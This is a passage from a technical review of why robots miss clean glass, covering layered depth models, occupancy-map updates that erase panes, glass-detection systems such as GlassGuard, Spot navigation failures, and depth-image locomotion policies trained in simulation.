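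Depth Any Seen gives each of its four outputs a probability *q* that the surface exists, and its loss covers depth and existence together. Suppose a pixel shows only a brick wall, and two outputs have the right depth. If both have *q* = 0.9, the probability that exactly one exists is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If one has 0.95 and the other 0.05, that probability is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.91. Training therefore pushes the network toward a high *q* for one output and a low *q* for the other.

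The table compares this with a version of the same network that always uses all four outputs. The figures are averages over four training runs.

| | Always four outputs | With existence probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Four-point order correct, LayeredDepth | 67.4% | 61.7% |
| Returned a depth for an absent layer, LayeredDepth | 98.4% | 11.6% |
| Found the second surface at transparent points, MD-3k | 100% | 81.5% |
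| Invented a second surface at opaque points, MD-3k | 98.5% | 19.2% |

The false surfaces mostly disappear, but so do some real ones. At 18.5% of the transparent points, the model no longer gives a second surface, even though the software kept every output with an existence probability above 1%. The measure doesn't show whether the remaining surface is the glass or the background. If only the background remains, a robot may not stop before it hits the glass.

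Counting surfaces is also harder than it appears from overall accuracy. In the rendered images, 87.5% of the pixels that show any surface show exactly one, so a program that always answered "one" would be right that often. The standard version of Depth Any Seen was right 88.2% of the time overall, but only 52.3% of the time at pixels with four surfaces. A version that matched its outputs to the true layers in a fixed order got 71.4% at those pixels, so sorting the layers has at least this advantage. A third version, trained with an explicit count, reached 95.0% overall but missed more of the second and third surfaces.

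Bian and colleagues use a simpler rule in their variant for transparent objects, which predicts two depths per pixel, each with a weight between 0 and 1. If the weights add up to more than 1.5, the software treats the pixel as transparent and keeps both depths. Otherwise it keeps the likelier one. If a wall has a weight of 1.0 and a faint pane in front of it has 0.4, the sum is 1.4. If their peaks are equally wide, the software keeps the wall and drops the pane, although the network detected it. To be safer, a robot could keep the nearer depth in such cases, but this would produce more false blockages.

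### Occupancy volumes

An occupancy volume is a three-dimensional occupancy map made of small cubes. It can hold several surfaces along one line of sight, so it can represent both the pane at 2 m and the wall at 6 m without separate layers. Networks that predict these volumes directly from images are common in research on self-driving cars.

The drawback of a 3D grid is the memory it needs. Li and colleagues point out that the number of cells grows with the cube of the resolution, and that the cell size limits the detail. A room of 10 × 10 × 3 m has 2.4 million cells with a 5 cm grid and 300 million with a 1 cm grid. Four depth layers of 640 × 480 pixels take 1.2 million values, however large the room is.

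If the camera sees both the pane at 2 m and the wall at 6 m along one line of sight, nothing opaque stands between them. Software can therefore convert the list of layers into a volume, as long as a reading at 6 m doesn't erase the cells at 2 m.

Neither format adds evidence that the pane exists, and no output format can recover a clean pane that leaves no trace in the image. A network that predicts an occupancy volume from a photograph starts with the same pixels as a depth model, and lidar labels that miss the glass would cause the same errors in both.

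### Memory, speed and tests on robots

Wen and Deng report 356 million parameters for SeeGroup and 428 million for the multi-head design. At 4 bytes each, SeeGroup's parameters take about 1.4 GB. The output, four layers of 518 × 518 pixels, takes only about 4 MB.

They also report 9.41 seconds of GPU time per image. That seems too long for the 1.23 trillion calculations they report per image, which a modern graphics processor should complete in a fraction of a second, so the unit may be wrong. If the unit is right, a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel more than 9 m between depth maps.

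Other layered models are clearly fast enough. LaRI predicts its layers of points in 31.5 milliseconds, or about 32 images per second, although this appears to exclude the separate network that decides where each pixel's list of points ends. Bian and colleagues' method for object edges is about as fast, and its variant for glass has fewer outputs.

These models were tested on photographs, video and rendered images rather than on robots, which is a bigger gap in the evidence than speed. Xu and Huang came closest to testing on a robot. They reconstructed part of a scene from one photograph, simulated a small walking robot on several routes through it, and rejected the routes that crossed a reconstructed surface. They left closed-loop control, in which a robot steers by new images as it moves, to future work. They also checked the routes only against first-layer surfaces, which an ordinary depth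 map could have stored.

Xu and Huang mention ASGrasp, a 2024 system that reconstructs two layers from a colour image and active stereo so that a robot hand can grasp transparent objects. Because it uses more input than a single photograph and works on objects within arm's reach, it provides little evidence about whether a robot could notice a glass door while driving towards it.

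## From a wrong depth to a planned path through glass

A robot that misses a glass door in one depth image may get a correct reading a moment later. Mapping software combines many readings so that occasional errors cancel out. This works for a matt wall, which the sensor detects almost every time. At clean glass, most readings are wrong and outweigh the few correct ones.

Robots usually build an occupancy map from depth readings, and a planner uses that map to choose a path. Each reading counts as a hit for the cell that contains the measured point and as a pass for every cell between that point and the sensor. At the corridor's glass door, a reading of 6 m is therefore also evidence that the cell containing the pane, at 2 m, is empty.

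### How repeated readings erase a pane

Hornung, Wurm and colleagues (2013), in *OctoMap*, describe the update rule of a free 3D mapping program. For each cell, the program stores the log-odds

$$L = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

where *P* is the estimated probability that the cell is occupied. A cell starts at *P* = 0.5, which gives *L* = 0. In their experiments with laser scanners, every hit adds 0.85 and every pass subtracts 0.4.

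Suppose 20 beams cross the same cell of the glass door one after another. The pane returns only the tenth, and the other 19 travel on to the wall:

$$L = 0.85 - 19 \times 0.4 = -6.75, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{6.75}} \approx 0.001$$

After 20 readings, the map puts the chance of an obstacle at 0.1%, down from 50% before the robot had looked at all.

Hornung and colleagues limit *L* to values between −2 and 3.5, a step known as clamping. Clamping saves memory and lets the map adapt quickly when something moves. The table shows the same 20 beams with and without the limits.

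| Readings so far | *P* without limits | *P* with limits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 passes | 2.7% | 12% |
| 9 passes, 1 hit | 6.0% | 24% |
| 9 passes, 1 hit, 10 more passes | 0.1% | 12% |

Clamping stops the error from growing. From *L* = −2, three hits in a row mark the pane as occupied, whereas from −6.75 it would take eight. But the upper limit also makes it easier for the map to lose a pane it has already recorded. Even after hundreds of hits, *L* is at most 3.5, so nine passes turn the cell free again. A depth camera that takes 30 images a second can deliver nine passes in 0.3 seconds.

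The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the wrong thing about the sensor. If the sensor would detect an object in the cell with probability *q*, a pass should change *L* by ln(1 − *q*). Subtracting 0.4 corresponds to *q* ≈ 0.33, which is cautious for a wall. For a pane at an angle with a wall behind it, *q* is close to zero, so a pass should change almost nothing. The rule also adds up the passes as if they were independent evidence, although they all miss the pane for the same reason.

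Under the conditions of Foster and colleagues' atrium test, passes through a glass cell can far outnumber hits. They drove a lidar at about 1 m/s, and it scanned 40 times a second. If a pane stands 1 m to the side of the robot's path with a wall behind it, the robot sees a 5 cm cell on the pane at angles within 60° of the perpendicular for about 3.5 m of travel, or about 140 scans. The lidar detects the pane only within a band about 2° wide, so roughly three of those scans hit the cell. With OctoMap's values, the third hit raises *L* to 0.55 and the cell becomes occupied, but two passes later, after about a twentieth of a second, it is free again.

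Foster and colleagues solved much of this by changing when a beam that passes through a cell counts as evidence that the cell is empty. For every cell, their program records the widest continuous range of angles from which the lidar detected something there. It lowers the cell's value only if the lidar crosses that range again and detects nothing. This kept 95% of the atrium's glass walls, compared with 13% for the standard map. It also kept 5.2% of the false obstacle cells produced by reflections, up from 2.2%. The method still needs the lidar to face each part of the pane nearly squarely at least once, so it can't help a robot that approaches a new pane at an angle.

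### Two stopped runs with a Spot robot

In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) ran into the problem on a real robot while testing something else. They had Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, search part of a university floor for 11 kinds of object, such as a fridge, a backpack or a whiteboard marker. It looked for each object three times from each of two starting points, for a total of 66 trials.

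The robot used the standard chain. A RealSense D435 camera supplied depth images, and a small computer reduced each one to a flat laser scan. Software on another machine built an occupancy map with 5 cm cells. The search program then picked a frontier, a place where known free space borders unexplored space, and the planner NavFn computed a route to it.

Spot found the object in 30 trials (45.5%), compared with 53.9% for the same search method in simulation. In 15 of the 36 failures it stopped at the wrong object, in 14 it ran out of time, and in five it entered an area the researchers had ruled out. In the other two, trials 41 and 52, the camera did not register the glass wall between a hallway and an office. The search program chose a frontier inside the office, and the planner planned a path through the glass. Spot's own collision detection didn't react either, and an operator stopped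 the robot before it reached the wall.

Because the robot missed the glass, the office behind it looked like open, unexplored space. The robot chose the office as its destination and planned a route through the glass. An exploring robot is therefore more exposed to this error than one that repeats a known route.

Spot's built-in protection probably failed for the same reason as the map. It relies on five depth cameras around the body, according to Boston Dynamics' *How Spot Avoids Obstacles*. These are stereo cameras, and McDonald and Yu, engineers on the Spot team, write in *Put It in Context with Visual Foundation Models* that windows and glass doors can be "functionally invisible" to the robot. By default, Spot tries to stay about 7.5 cm from obstacles, and operators can add a cushion of up to 50 cm. Neither distance helps with an obstacle the cameras haven't detected.

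Two trials out of 66 are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the researchers didn't count how many times the robot came near glass without trouble. The success rate is also a poor measure of safety. Leaving out the two glass trials would raise it only from 45.5% to 46.9%, yet these were the only trials an operator had to stop for safety. Chua and colleagues conclude that the system needs close supervision until it can handle transparent surfaces.

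### GlassGuard: finding the pane from its frame

Guo and colleagues designed GlassGuard around the two requirements of no missed glass and no false blockage. Since the sensor rarely measures the pane itself, the system measures what surrounds it, in four steps:

1. An image model marks the glass in a colour photograph. It is a slimmed version of SAM3, a general model for outlining objects, and needs about a third less graphics memory. On one of two test sets it found 82.6% of the glass, against 89.5% for the full model. On the other it matched the full model.
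2. The system looks at the lidar points that fall inside the marked area and searches them for vertical posts and horizontal rails. These usually belong to the frame, which reflects laser light normally. Two posts or one rail define a candidate plane for the glass.
3. It checks the direction of the candidate against the photograph.
4. It adds accepted planes to a lasting map and removes those that later views contradict.

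The third step catches candidates that join the wrong posts, for example a window frame and a pillar behind it. A photograph has no distances, but a straight edge in it still limits the possible directions of the real edge. Two pixels on the edge give two lines of sight, **r** and **r′**. The real edge lies somewhere in the flat surface that these lines span, and the vector **n** = **r** × **r′** is perpendicular to that surface. The top of a pane is also normally horizontal, and so perpendicular to gravity **g**. Only one direction meets both conditions:

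$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{n} \times \mathbf{g}}{\lVert \mathbf{n} \times \mathbf{g} \rVert}$$

Suppose the axes point right, forward and up, and the lines of sight are (−1/2, 1, 1/2) and (1/3, 1, 1/3). Their cross product **n** is proportional to (−1, 2, −5), and **d** is proportional to (2, 1, 0), so the pane runs 1 m forward for every 2 m to the right. This direction is the same whether the pane is small and nearby or large and far away.

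The system rejects a lidar candidate if its direction differs too much from this result. The limit depends on the pane's length, because a wrong angle moves the ends of a long pane further out of place. For a 4 m pane the limit is about 11°, which would move each end about 38 cm if the pane turned about its middle. The check doesn't test distance, so a plane with the right direction can still be too near or too far. In the fourth step, the system deletes these misplaced planes, which drift away from the glass in the photographs as the robot moves. It also deletes planes that cross floor the robot has seen to be walkable.

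In every cycle, the system converts the current planes to dense points and adds them to the scan that the planner receives. This prevents beams that pass through the glass from gradually erasing the pane, which happens in an ordinary occupancy map.

Guo and colleagues drove a wheeled robot through nine indoor and outdoor scenes, by day and at night, for more than an hour and 2.1 km. They replayed the recordings through GlassGuard and two other methods, and compared the results with glass they had marked by hand. One of the other methods is MonoGlass3D, a neural network that predicts panes from a single photograph, and the other comes from Zheng and colleagues. The table uses voxels, or cubes of space, 1 m wide.

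| Method | Glass marked at some point | Glass marked from at least 5 m away | Glass within 2 m on the current map | False voxels per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoGlass3D | 61.0% | 34.6% | 98.1% | 290.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 44.4% | 28.0% | 83.1% | 85.4 |
| GlassGuard, same camera view | 82.1% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 16.7 |
| GlassGuard, panoramic camera | 85.2% | 71.4% | 89.1% | 15.3 |

With the same camera view as the other two methods, GlassGuard found more glass and produced 5 to 17 times fewer false voxels. MonoGlass3D has the best score for nearby glass because the test never deletes its detections, right or wrong, and its map contains 290 false voxels at a time. In some of Guo and colleagues' examples, this much clutter shortened the planned path or left the robot without one.

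The comparison may be unfair to Zheng and colleagues' method, which was designed for dense images from indoor depth cameras. Here it received lidar points, and some of the scenes were outdoors. It took 3.6 seconds per frame, compared with 0.74 seconds for GlassGuard.

### What the missing glass means for a robot

GlassGuard never marked about 18% of the glass that came into view, or 15% with the panoramic camera. Much of the missed glass may belong to panes that the system partly marked, so the robot wouldn't necessarily hit 18% of panes. Guo and colleagues don't report the figure by pane, and they present their planned paths as examples, without counting collisions or completed trips.

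A planner can route a robot through even a small gap in a mapped glass wall. It keeps the robot's centre at least the robot's radius away from marked cells. For a robot 60 cm wide, a gap of one 1 m voxel leaves a strip 40 cm wide for its centre to pass through. Planners also look for short routes, and a gap in the mapped wall is often a shortcut, so a robot is more likely to head for the gap than the gap's share of the wall suggests.

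The voxel size also makes the results look better than they are. With 0.5 m voxels, the share of glass that GlassGuard marks at some point falls from 82.1% to 72.5%. In the column for nearby glass, the test also counts a voxel as covered if a neighbouring one is occupied. A plane a metre behind the real pane could therefore count as full coverage, even though the robot would still hit the glass.

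The system also loses glass it had already found, mostly because one of its checks wrongly deletes a plane. The typical gap lasts two to five frames, and the system later restores 83–94% of the lost glass. If a frame is one processing cycle of about 0.7 seconds, the gap lasts 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, long enough for a robot moving at 1 m/s to reach a pane 1.5 m away.

### Correcting the depth image before mapping

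Zheng and colleagues work at an earlier step, repairing the depth image itself by fitting the output of a learned model, Depth Anything 3, to the depth camera's readings. False readings on the glass distort an ordinary fit of scale and offset over all pixels.

Their program instead divides the image into patches and picks a few random pixels from one patch at a time. It computes a scale and offset from those pixels alone, applies them to the whole image, and adds up the differences between the result and the camera's readings. After many draws, it keeps the scale and offset with the smallest total. These usually come from a wall or a floor, because a scale and offset computed there fit most of the image.

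A simplified case that fits only a scale shows where this breaks down. Suppose a pane at 2 m fills part of the image, the camera reads 6 m through it, and the solid surfaces are 2.5 m away on average. With the correct scale, the error is 4 m on every glass pixel and zero elsewhere. A scale that fits the glass readings makes every distance three times too long, so the error is zero on the glass and averages 5 m on the solid surfaces. The correct scale gives the lower average error only while the glass fills less than 5/9, or about 56%, of the image. If a robot drives straight at a glass wall, the glass will eventually fill more than that.

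On the 316 test images where the raw sensor was off by more than 3% on average, the new fit cut the error of Depth Anything 3 from 32.3% to 17.2%, which is still about 34 cm at a distance of 2 m.

On the other 601 images, where the raw sensor was by definition within 3%, the method's average error was 5.5%. So a robot that replaced its whole depth image with the method's output would get worse distances in about two thirds of these scenes. It would do better to use the corrected depth only where an image model detects glass.

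### Leaving doubtful areas unknown

Tsai's system ignores unreliable depth readings and slows the robot when there are many of them. It doesn't try to recover the pane. Tsai compared it with other ways of handling bad depth readings under severe glare.

| Method | Obstacle cells wrongly marked free | Free cells correctly marked free | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mapping | 1.2% | 51.5% | 28.6% |
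| Strict filter on stereo matches | 0.8% | 41.0% | 55.1% |
| TDCNet, which fills in depth | 8.4% | 82.5% | 72.0% |
| HDCNet, which fills in depth | 6.5% | 86.0% | 81.5% |
| Tsai's system | 1.8% | 89.7% | 91.4% |

The strict filter misses the fewest obstacles but leaves little space marked as free. The two networks that fill in missing depth recover most of the free space but miss several times as many obstacles. Tsai's system misses nearly as few obstacles as the strict filter and keeps the most free space. It also cut the trips in which the robot came within 15 cm of an obstacle from 49 of 98 to 5 of 105.

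The system gives each reading a reliability *R* between 0 and 1 and uses it as a weight. The weight alone wouldn't protect a pane, because many passes move a cell's occupancy towards 0.5 − 0.5*R*. At *R* = 0.2 that is 0.4, still below the neutral 0.5. The system therefore also discards readings with *R* below 0.3. In Tsai's tests, weights alone gave 65.2% completed trips, the cut-off alone 85.5%, and both together 91.4%.

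The training method may have a weakness at clean glass. To label a reading's reliability, Tsai compares it with the median of five successive images from the same depth camera, aligned by an independent lidar. Glare changes as the robot moves, so the readings differ and get a low label. But if the camera measures the wall behind a clean pane in all five images, the readings match, so they are labeled reliable and the network learns to trust them. Tsai acknowledges that label errors remain at transparent boundaries and that the system can still leave out obstacles at glass façades. In scenes with glass walls and automatic doors, the robot completed 44 of 50 trips, compared with 17 of 40 for standard mapping. Tsai doesn't report collisions separately for these scenes.

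Marking an area as unknown also helps only if the planner avoids unknown cells, as Tsai's does. According to Nav2's documentation, NavFn, the planner in the Spot trials, plans through them by default. Changing that setting would probably not have prevented the two Spot failures. The search program found a frontier inside the office, so the map must already have shown free space beyond the glass.

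Slowing down helps even if the robot doesn't find the pane, because a robot moving at 0.15 m/s has 9% of the kinetic energy it has at 0.50 m/s and does less damage in a collision. But a clean pane with a wall behind it may not make enough pixels look unreliable to trigger the slowdown.

### Missed glass against blocked routes

Guo and colleagues switched off one part of GlassGuard at a time and measured the effect in four scenes. The results show the conflict between the two requirements.

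| Version of GlassGuard | Glass within 2 m on the current map | False voxels per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.7% | 19.4 |
| Without the check from later viewpoints | 97.1% | 18.7 |
| Without the floor check | 97.1% | 25.8 |
| Without merging of overlapping planes | 96.7% | 33.8 |
| Without the direction check | 97.0% | 34.0 |
| Without any lasting map management | 99.0% | 87.7 |

Every version with fewer checks kept more of the nearby glass on the map. Four scenes are a small sample, and the results varied by several points between scenes, but the direction was the same in all five rows. The check from later viewpoints seems a poor trade-off here, since it reduces the nearby glass kept by 5.4 points without reducing the false voxels on the map at any one time. However, it removes planes at the wrong distance that the other checks can't catch, which lowers the number of false voxels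 that accumulate over a whole run by 10%.

How much false blockage is acceptable depends on what each error costs. If a collision costs *C* and an unnecessary detour costs *B*, a robot should treat a cell as occupied when

$$P > \frac{B}{B + C}$$

The common threshold of 50% is right only if the two errors are equally bad. If a collision is 50 times as bad as a detour, the threshold should be about 2%. But an ordinary occupancy map can't use such a threshold at glass. With OctoMap's limits, *P* never falls below 12%, so a 2% threshold would mark every cell as blocked. After a few passes, a cell on the pane also falls to 12%, the same as a cell in open air, so no threshold can separate them. The robot has to get evidence of the glass from another source, such as the frame or the photograph.

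Too many blocked cells can also keep a robot from reaching its destination. Under severe glare, the robot completed only 28 of Tsai's 98 trips with standard mapping, mostly because false obstacles blocked the way. Boston Dynamics' *Hazard Avoidance* describes a service that lets other software tell Spot about obstacles its cameras may miss, including glass walls. It warns that overly aggressive use can leave Spot unable to reach its destination or even to move. If the robot is too cautious, the documentation advises shrinking the hazard or choosing a more permissive type. With a real pane, either change could reopen the path through the glass.

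The service also has a milder setting that discourages routes through an area without closing it. Where there might be a pane of glass, this setting would send the robot around whenever there is another route. If there is none, the robot would still drive at the glass, so the setting is safe only with a low speed or a sensor that can confirm the pane at close range.

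## Robots trained to act directly on depth images

When a robot plans on a map, its developers can correct the map if it misses a pane, for example through Spot's hazard service. A depth policy is a neural network that turns depth images directly into movement commands, without a map. Researchers use depth policies on walking robots because the robot's position is too uncertain during a fast climb or jump to build an accurate map. But when such a robot stumbles or hits something, developers can't tell whether it misjudged the obstacle or simply moved badly, as Rudin, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parkour in the wild*.

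### Training in a simulator

Rudin and colleagues trained a policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, in three stages:

1. They trained nine expert policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Each expert mastered one kind of terrain, such as gaps, boxes or rock piles. The experts received an elevation map, a grid of exact ground heights around the robot. Researchers call this privileged information, because a real robot doesn't have it.
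2. They trained a single student network to imitate all nine experts. The student received images from four simulated depth cameras instead of the elevation map. It steered the simulated robot, and training pushed each of its commands towards the one that the expert for that terrain would have given.
3. They trained the student further by reinforcement learning, on the old terrains and on 3D scans of rubble from search-and-rescue training sites.

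The third stage raised the student's success rate from 14.9% to 94.9% on scanned rubble it had never encountered. The researchers then ran the policy on the real robot without further training.

The simulator supplies exact depth. *Aerial Gym Simulator* (Kulkarni, Rehberg and Alexis, 2025) describes a program for training drones that casts one ray per pixel, finds where the ray meets the 3D model of an obstacle, and stores the depth of that point. If a developer adds a pane of glass as an ordinary object, it appears in the depth image as clearly as a brick wall.

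### Making simulated depth look real

Robots trained on exact depth images are poorly prepared for a real camera. In *StairMaster*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this on hollow stairs, which have gaps between the treads and are often made of reflective metal or grating. Their robot climbed stairs with a 37° slope in 93% of 30 trials when trained with simulated camera errors, and in 50% when trained without them. On a 55° slope, the rates were 63% and 17%.

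Rudin and colleagues imitated the errors of the RealSense D435i cameras on their robot. They rendered images of only 48 × 32 pixels and changed them in five steps:

1. They limited all depths to 2 m. They also set readings below 0.15 m to 2 m, as if nothing were there.
2. At sudden jumps in depth, they randomly emptied pixels or swapped them with their neighbours.
3. They set whole patches of the image to 2 m to imitate missing data. The patches changed slowly, so a hole lasted for several images.
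4. They removed the leftmost one to five columns, where a stereo camera can't match nearby objects.
5. They blurred the result.

On the real robot, the software shrinks, limits and blurs the camera's images in the same way.

In *Now You See That*, Sun, Su and colleagues (2026) imitated depth-camera errors in more detail to train a humanoid robot. Their program renders depth from a left and a right viewpoint and keeps a pixel only if the two depths agree within 5–20%. It then adds noise that grows with distance, slight lens distortions and scale errors. In a simulated test with realistic depth noise, the policy succeeded in 98.9% of runs, compared with 90.4% when trained without the left-right check and 43.0% when trained with only simple noise. On real stairs, platforms and gaps, it succeeded in 88 of 90 trials.

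Even this method doesn't imitate the effect of glass, because both rendered views are exact and would match on a pane. They differ mainly beside edges, where one camera sees a surface that is hidden from the other.

The systems also assign different values to missing readings. The table includes two more policies for four-legged robots, from *DAWN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

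| System | Value of missing data in training |
|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues | 2 m, the maximum |
| Sun and colleagues | Zero, which the later limits raise to 0.3 m, the minimum |
| Choi and colleagues | At edges, the largest depth among the neighbouring pixels |
| Wang and colleagues | Patches at either the minimum or the maximum |

When the robot stands 1 m from the glass door in the corridor, the wall beyond the door is 5 m from the robot. Rudin and colleagues' rules change a 5 m reading through the glass to 2 m. They also give 2 m for a missing reading and for an open doorway, so any difference the camera recorded between these cases is lost before the image reaches the policy.

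### The argument for an inherited blind spot

The case for expecting depth policies to walk into glass has three premises and a conclusion:

- The camera doesn't register a clean pane, so the pane is absent from the policy's input.
- The simulator never contains a solid obstacle that the simulated camera can't see.
- Nothing in training rewards caution in front of space that looks empty.
- The policy therefore treats the pane as open space.

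A policy computes its command from its images and body sensors. If a glass pane leaves no trace in either, the policy gives the same command as it would at an open doorway, however it was trained. If the glass does leave a trace, such as a frame, a smudge or a patch of missing data, the simulator and the rewards help to explain why a policy might ignore it.

The premise about the camera is well supported. Wang, Choi, Tang, Rudin and their colleagues all used cameras from the RealSense D435 family. Chua and colleagues' Spot robot carried the same kind of camera when it failed to register a glass wall.

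In the simulator, the artificial holes sometimes cover part of a solid obstacle, so the policy does encounter obstacles that are partly invisible. But it never encounters one that stays invisible from every angle, as a clean pane of glass can.

The claim about caution fits some reward schemes better than others. In Rudin and colleagues' final training stage, a robot moving slower than 0.2 m/s gets a "don't wait" penalty, weighted the same as the penalty for hitting something with a knee or shank. Wang and colleagues penalise a robot that stands still when commanded to walk. *ClearNav* (2026), a drone policy, instead penalises high speed near obstacles in any direction. It calculates distance from the simulator's exact geometry, so the drone is penalised even for speeding past obstacles that its 89° camera can't see. This rewards caution about unseen obstacles, but it can teach the policy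 to be careful near glass only if the simulator contains glass and the image offers some hint of it.

The best test would be to send a robot with a depth policy towards a real glass door. A literature search in December 2026 found no such trial, though some may exist. Rudin, Sawant, Choi and Tang and their colleagues report no trials with a pane or mirror as an obstacle, though several name reflective surfaces as a problem. The argument is therefore a prediction, supported by what cameras do at glass and how these policies work.

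### Memory and touch

Most depth policies have some memory, so they could in principle use earlier views of a pane. Rudin and colleagues found that their policy needed memory to make good use of depth images, but that this memory faded quickly. After walking up to a box until it was too close for the camera, the robot climbed the box if it continued immediately, but walked into it if it first stood there for a few seconds. Memory can also keep only what the camera recorded, so it might retain a door frame that has left the picture, but not a pane that never appeared in any image.

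Rudin and colleagues' robot sometimes had to bump into a table before it crouched to go under it, and the researchers conclude that the policy had learned to notice obstacles by touch when its vision failed. *Robust Robot Walker* (2024) goes further and trains a policy without any camera to get past bars, strings and small pits, partly because depth readings of thin objects are so unreliable.

But a robot has to hit an obstacle to feel it. That may be harmless when a leg brushes a string, but much more dangerous when a robot walks into a glass door at full speed. In *CAP* (2026), a humanoid robot with its camera covered couldn't cross the tested platforms and gaps by body sensing alone.

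*Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) shows how a drone can use touch safely, though with a planner instead of a depth policy. A standard system planned a path straight through a glass door, which the researchers didn't let the drone fly. With their own system, the drone detected possible glass, touched it gently to confirm it, and then flew over the door frame. The whole flight covered 6.58 m in 24 seconds. The method requires the drone to detect possible glass before touching it, which the depth policies described here aren't trained to do.

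### Adding a greyscale image

An ordinary image may show an obstacle that a depth camera misses. Sawant, Zanatta and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a drone in *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements*. They first trained a network to compress a depth image and a greyscale image of the same scene into 64 numbers, from which a second network had to rebuild the depth image. In half of the training examples, they covered 20–50% of the depth image with invalid patches but still required the complete depth image as output. The networks could use the greyscale image to fill the gaps.

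The researchers trained the flight policy on these 64 numbers by reinforcement learning. The simulated drone had 10 seconds to cross a room, and in some simulations invalid patches covered half of its depth image. They compared the policy with an earlier one that used only depth and had been trained only on undamaged images.

| Depth images | Obstacles | Reached the goal: depth only | Reached the goal: with greyscale | Crashed: depth only | Crashed: with greyscale |
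|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 10 | 91.02% | 78.10% | 5.25% | 19.58% |
| Undamaged | 20 | 74.84% | 66.93% | 15.65% | 30.19% |
| Half covered | 10 | 0.04% | 68.10% | 41.69% | 29.97% |
| Half covered | 20 | 0.00% | 32.79% | 52.66% | 60.62% |

The new policy was far better at reaching the goal with damaged depth. But it crashed more often than the old policy when the depth was good and, with 20 obstacles, even when the depth was damaged. The new policy had both the greyscale image and practice with damaged depth, while the old policy had neither, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

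In the real test, the drone flew down a corridor past five or six upright panels. Sawant and colleagues switched off the depth camera's infrared projector, which degraded an average of 25–30% of the depth pixels. The drone reached its goal in all seven flights, each with a different arrangement of panels.

Glass is a harder case than these panels. The panels were visible in the greyscale image, and much of the damaged depth was recognisable as such. A clean pane with a wall behind it gives depth readings that look valid, and the greyscale image shows the same wall, so both images suggest an open path. The network's response to a faint reflection also depends on how windows are labelled in its depth training data, a set of rendered scenes called TartanAir.

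### Missing data as a warning sign

A policy could learn to slow down when a large part of the depth image is missing. Sawant and colleagues' tests contain a hint of this. In a room with no obstacles, the depth-only policy given damaged images reached the goal in 0.28% of runs, crashed in 27% and ran out of time in 72%. It may have treated the invalid patches as nearby obstacles and avoided them, although the researchers don't examine the cause.

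Policies are usually trained on images with holes placed at random, as in the work of Rudin and colleagues, so a hole is no more likely in front of an obstacle than in front of open space. A policy that learns from such images has no reason to treat a hole as dangerous. The test in *DeRep* (2026) also places holes at random, setting 1–10% of the pixels to zero. A glass pane would instead produce one large, connected hole with straight edges.

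Wang and colleagues taught their policy to recognise unreliable depth images. One part of the network estimates how uncertain its reading of the terrain is, and another, the gate, blocks the camera's information when it looks corrupted. The gate closes when its score falls below 0.5 and reopens at 0.8, which keeps it from rapidly opening and closing. In simulation with heavy image damage, the robot crossed five kinds of terrain with success rates of 95–100%, compared with 73–96% for a version without the gate.

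On the real robot, the researchers covered the camera, shone a torch into it and waved a mirror in front of it, among other disturbances. They ran five trials for each combination of speed and terrain, and the robot failed only on stairs with strong artificial motion blur. This is the closest any of these studies came to a mirror test, but the mirror only disturbed the camera's view and was never an obstacle.

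When the gate closes, the robot keeps walking at the commanded speed and feels its way with its legs. Similarly, the humanoid in *VB-Com* (2025) switches to a policy without vision when poor perception disrupts its walking. Continuing to walk is sensible on stairs, where a sudden stop could cause a fall, but at a glass door the robot would walk into the glass. Tsai's wheeled robot, which slows down when too many pixels are unreliable, is safer there.

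### Removing noise from the depth image

Choi and colleagues trained their policy to tolerate camera noise. Its network learns to reconstruct a clean depth image from a noisy one. It is also trained to encode the noisy and clean versions of a scene in nearly the same way. The simulated noise consists of small random errors, missing pixels at edges and scattered false specks at a distance.

In simulation, the policy crossed stairs, gaps and steps in 96.9% of runs on average. This result closed 77% of the gap between an earlier method trained on clean depth and an ideal policy that always receives clean depth. Doubling the noise on the hardest terrain lowered the new policy's success rate by 6.5 percentage points and the earlier method's by 17.5.

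They then ran the policies on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, with all the camera's built-in filters off. The methods performed similarly indoors. The table shows the number of successes in ten outdoor trials at the hardest setting for each obstacle.

| Obstacle | Trained on clean depth | Trained on noisy depth | Trained to remove noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, 18 cm high | 6 | 7 | 8 |
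| Gap, 70 cm wide | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Step, 45 cm high | 5 | 5 | 7 |

With ten trials each, these differences amount to one to three runs. They do at least point the same way as the simulation.

The method probably offers little protection against glass. A clear pane adds no noise to the image, so the network has nothing to remove and should faithfully reproduce the wall behind the pane. If the pane leaves a hole in the image, the network may fill it with whatever usually belongs there, which in a corridor would be more corridor.

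### Training with simulated glass

A developer could add invisible panes to the simulator by including them in the physics program but leaving them out of the rendered image. Whether this would help depends on the training method.

A student that imitates a teacher would have the same problem as a depth model at a mixed pixel. Suppose one in 100 corridor views contains an invisible pane. The teacher has exact geometry, so it stops at the pane and otherwise walks at 1 m/s. The student receives the same image in all 100 cases. If training minimises the squared error, the student learns to walk at the average speed, 0.99 m/s, and hits the pane.

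Reinforcement learning takes the consequences into account, but the usual rewards still favour walking on. Take the main rewards that Wang and colleagues used for their teacher, and apply them to a policy that learns directly from depth images. With a command to walk straight ahead at 1 m/s, a robot that obeys earns 1.5 points per step for its speed, 1 for its heading and 1 for not having failed, or 3.5 in total. If it stands still, the speed reward drops to

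$$1.5 \times e^{-(1-0)^2/0.25} = 1.5 \times e^{-4} \approx 0.03$$

and the robot also loses 1 point for being stuck, which leaves about 1.03. Contact between the robot's body and an obstacle ends the run and all further rewards. If *p* is the probability of an invisible pane ahead, stopping pays only when

$$1.03 > 3.5\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.71$$

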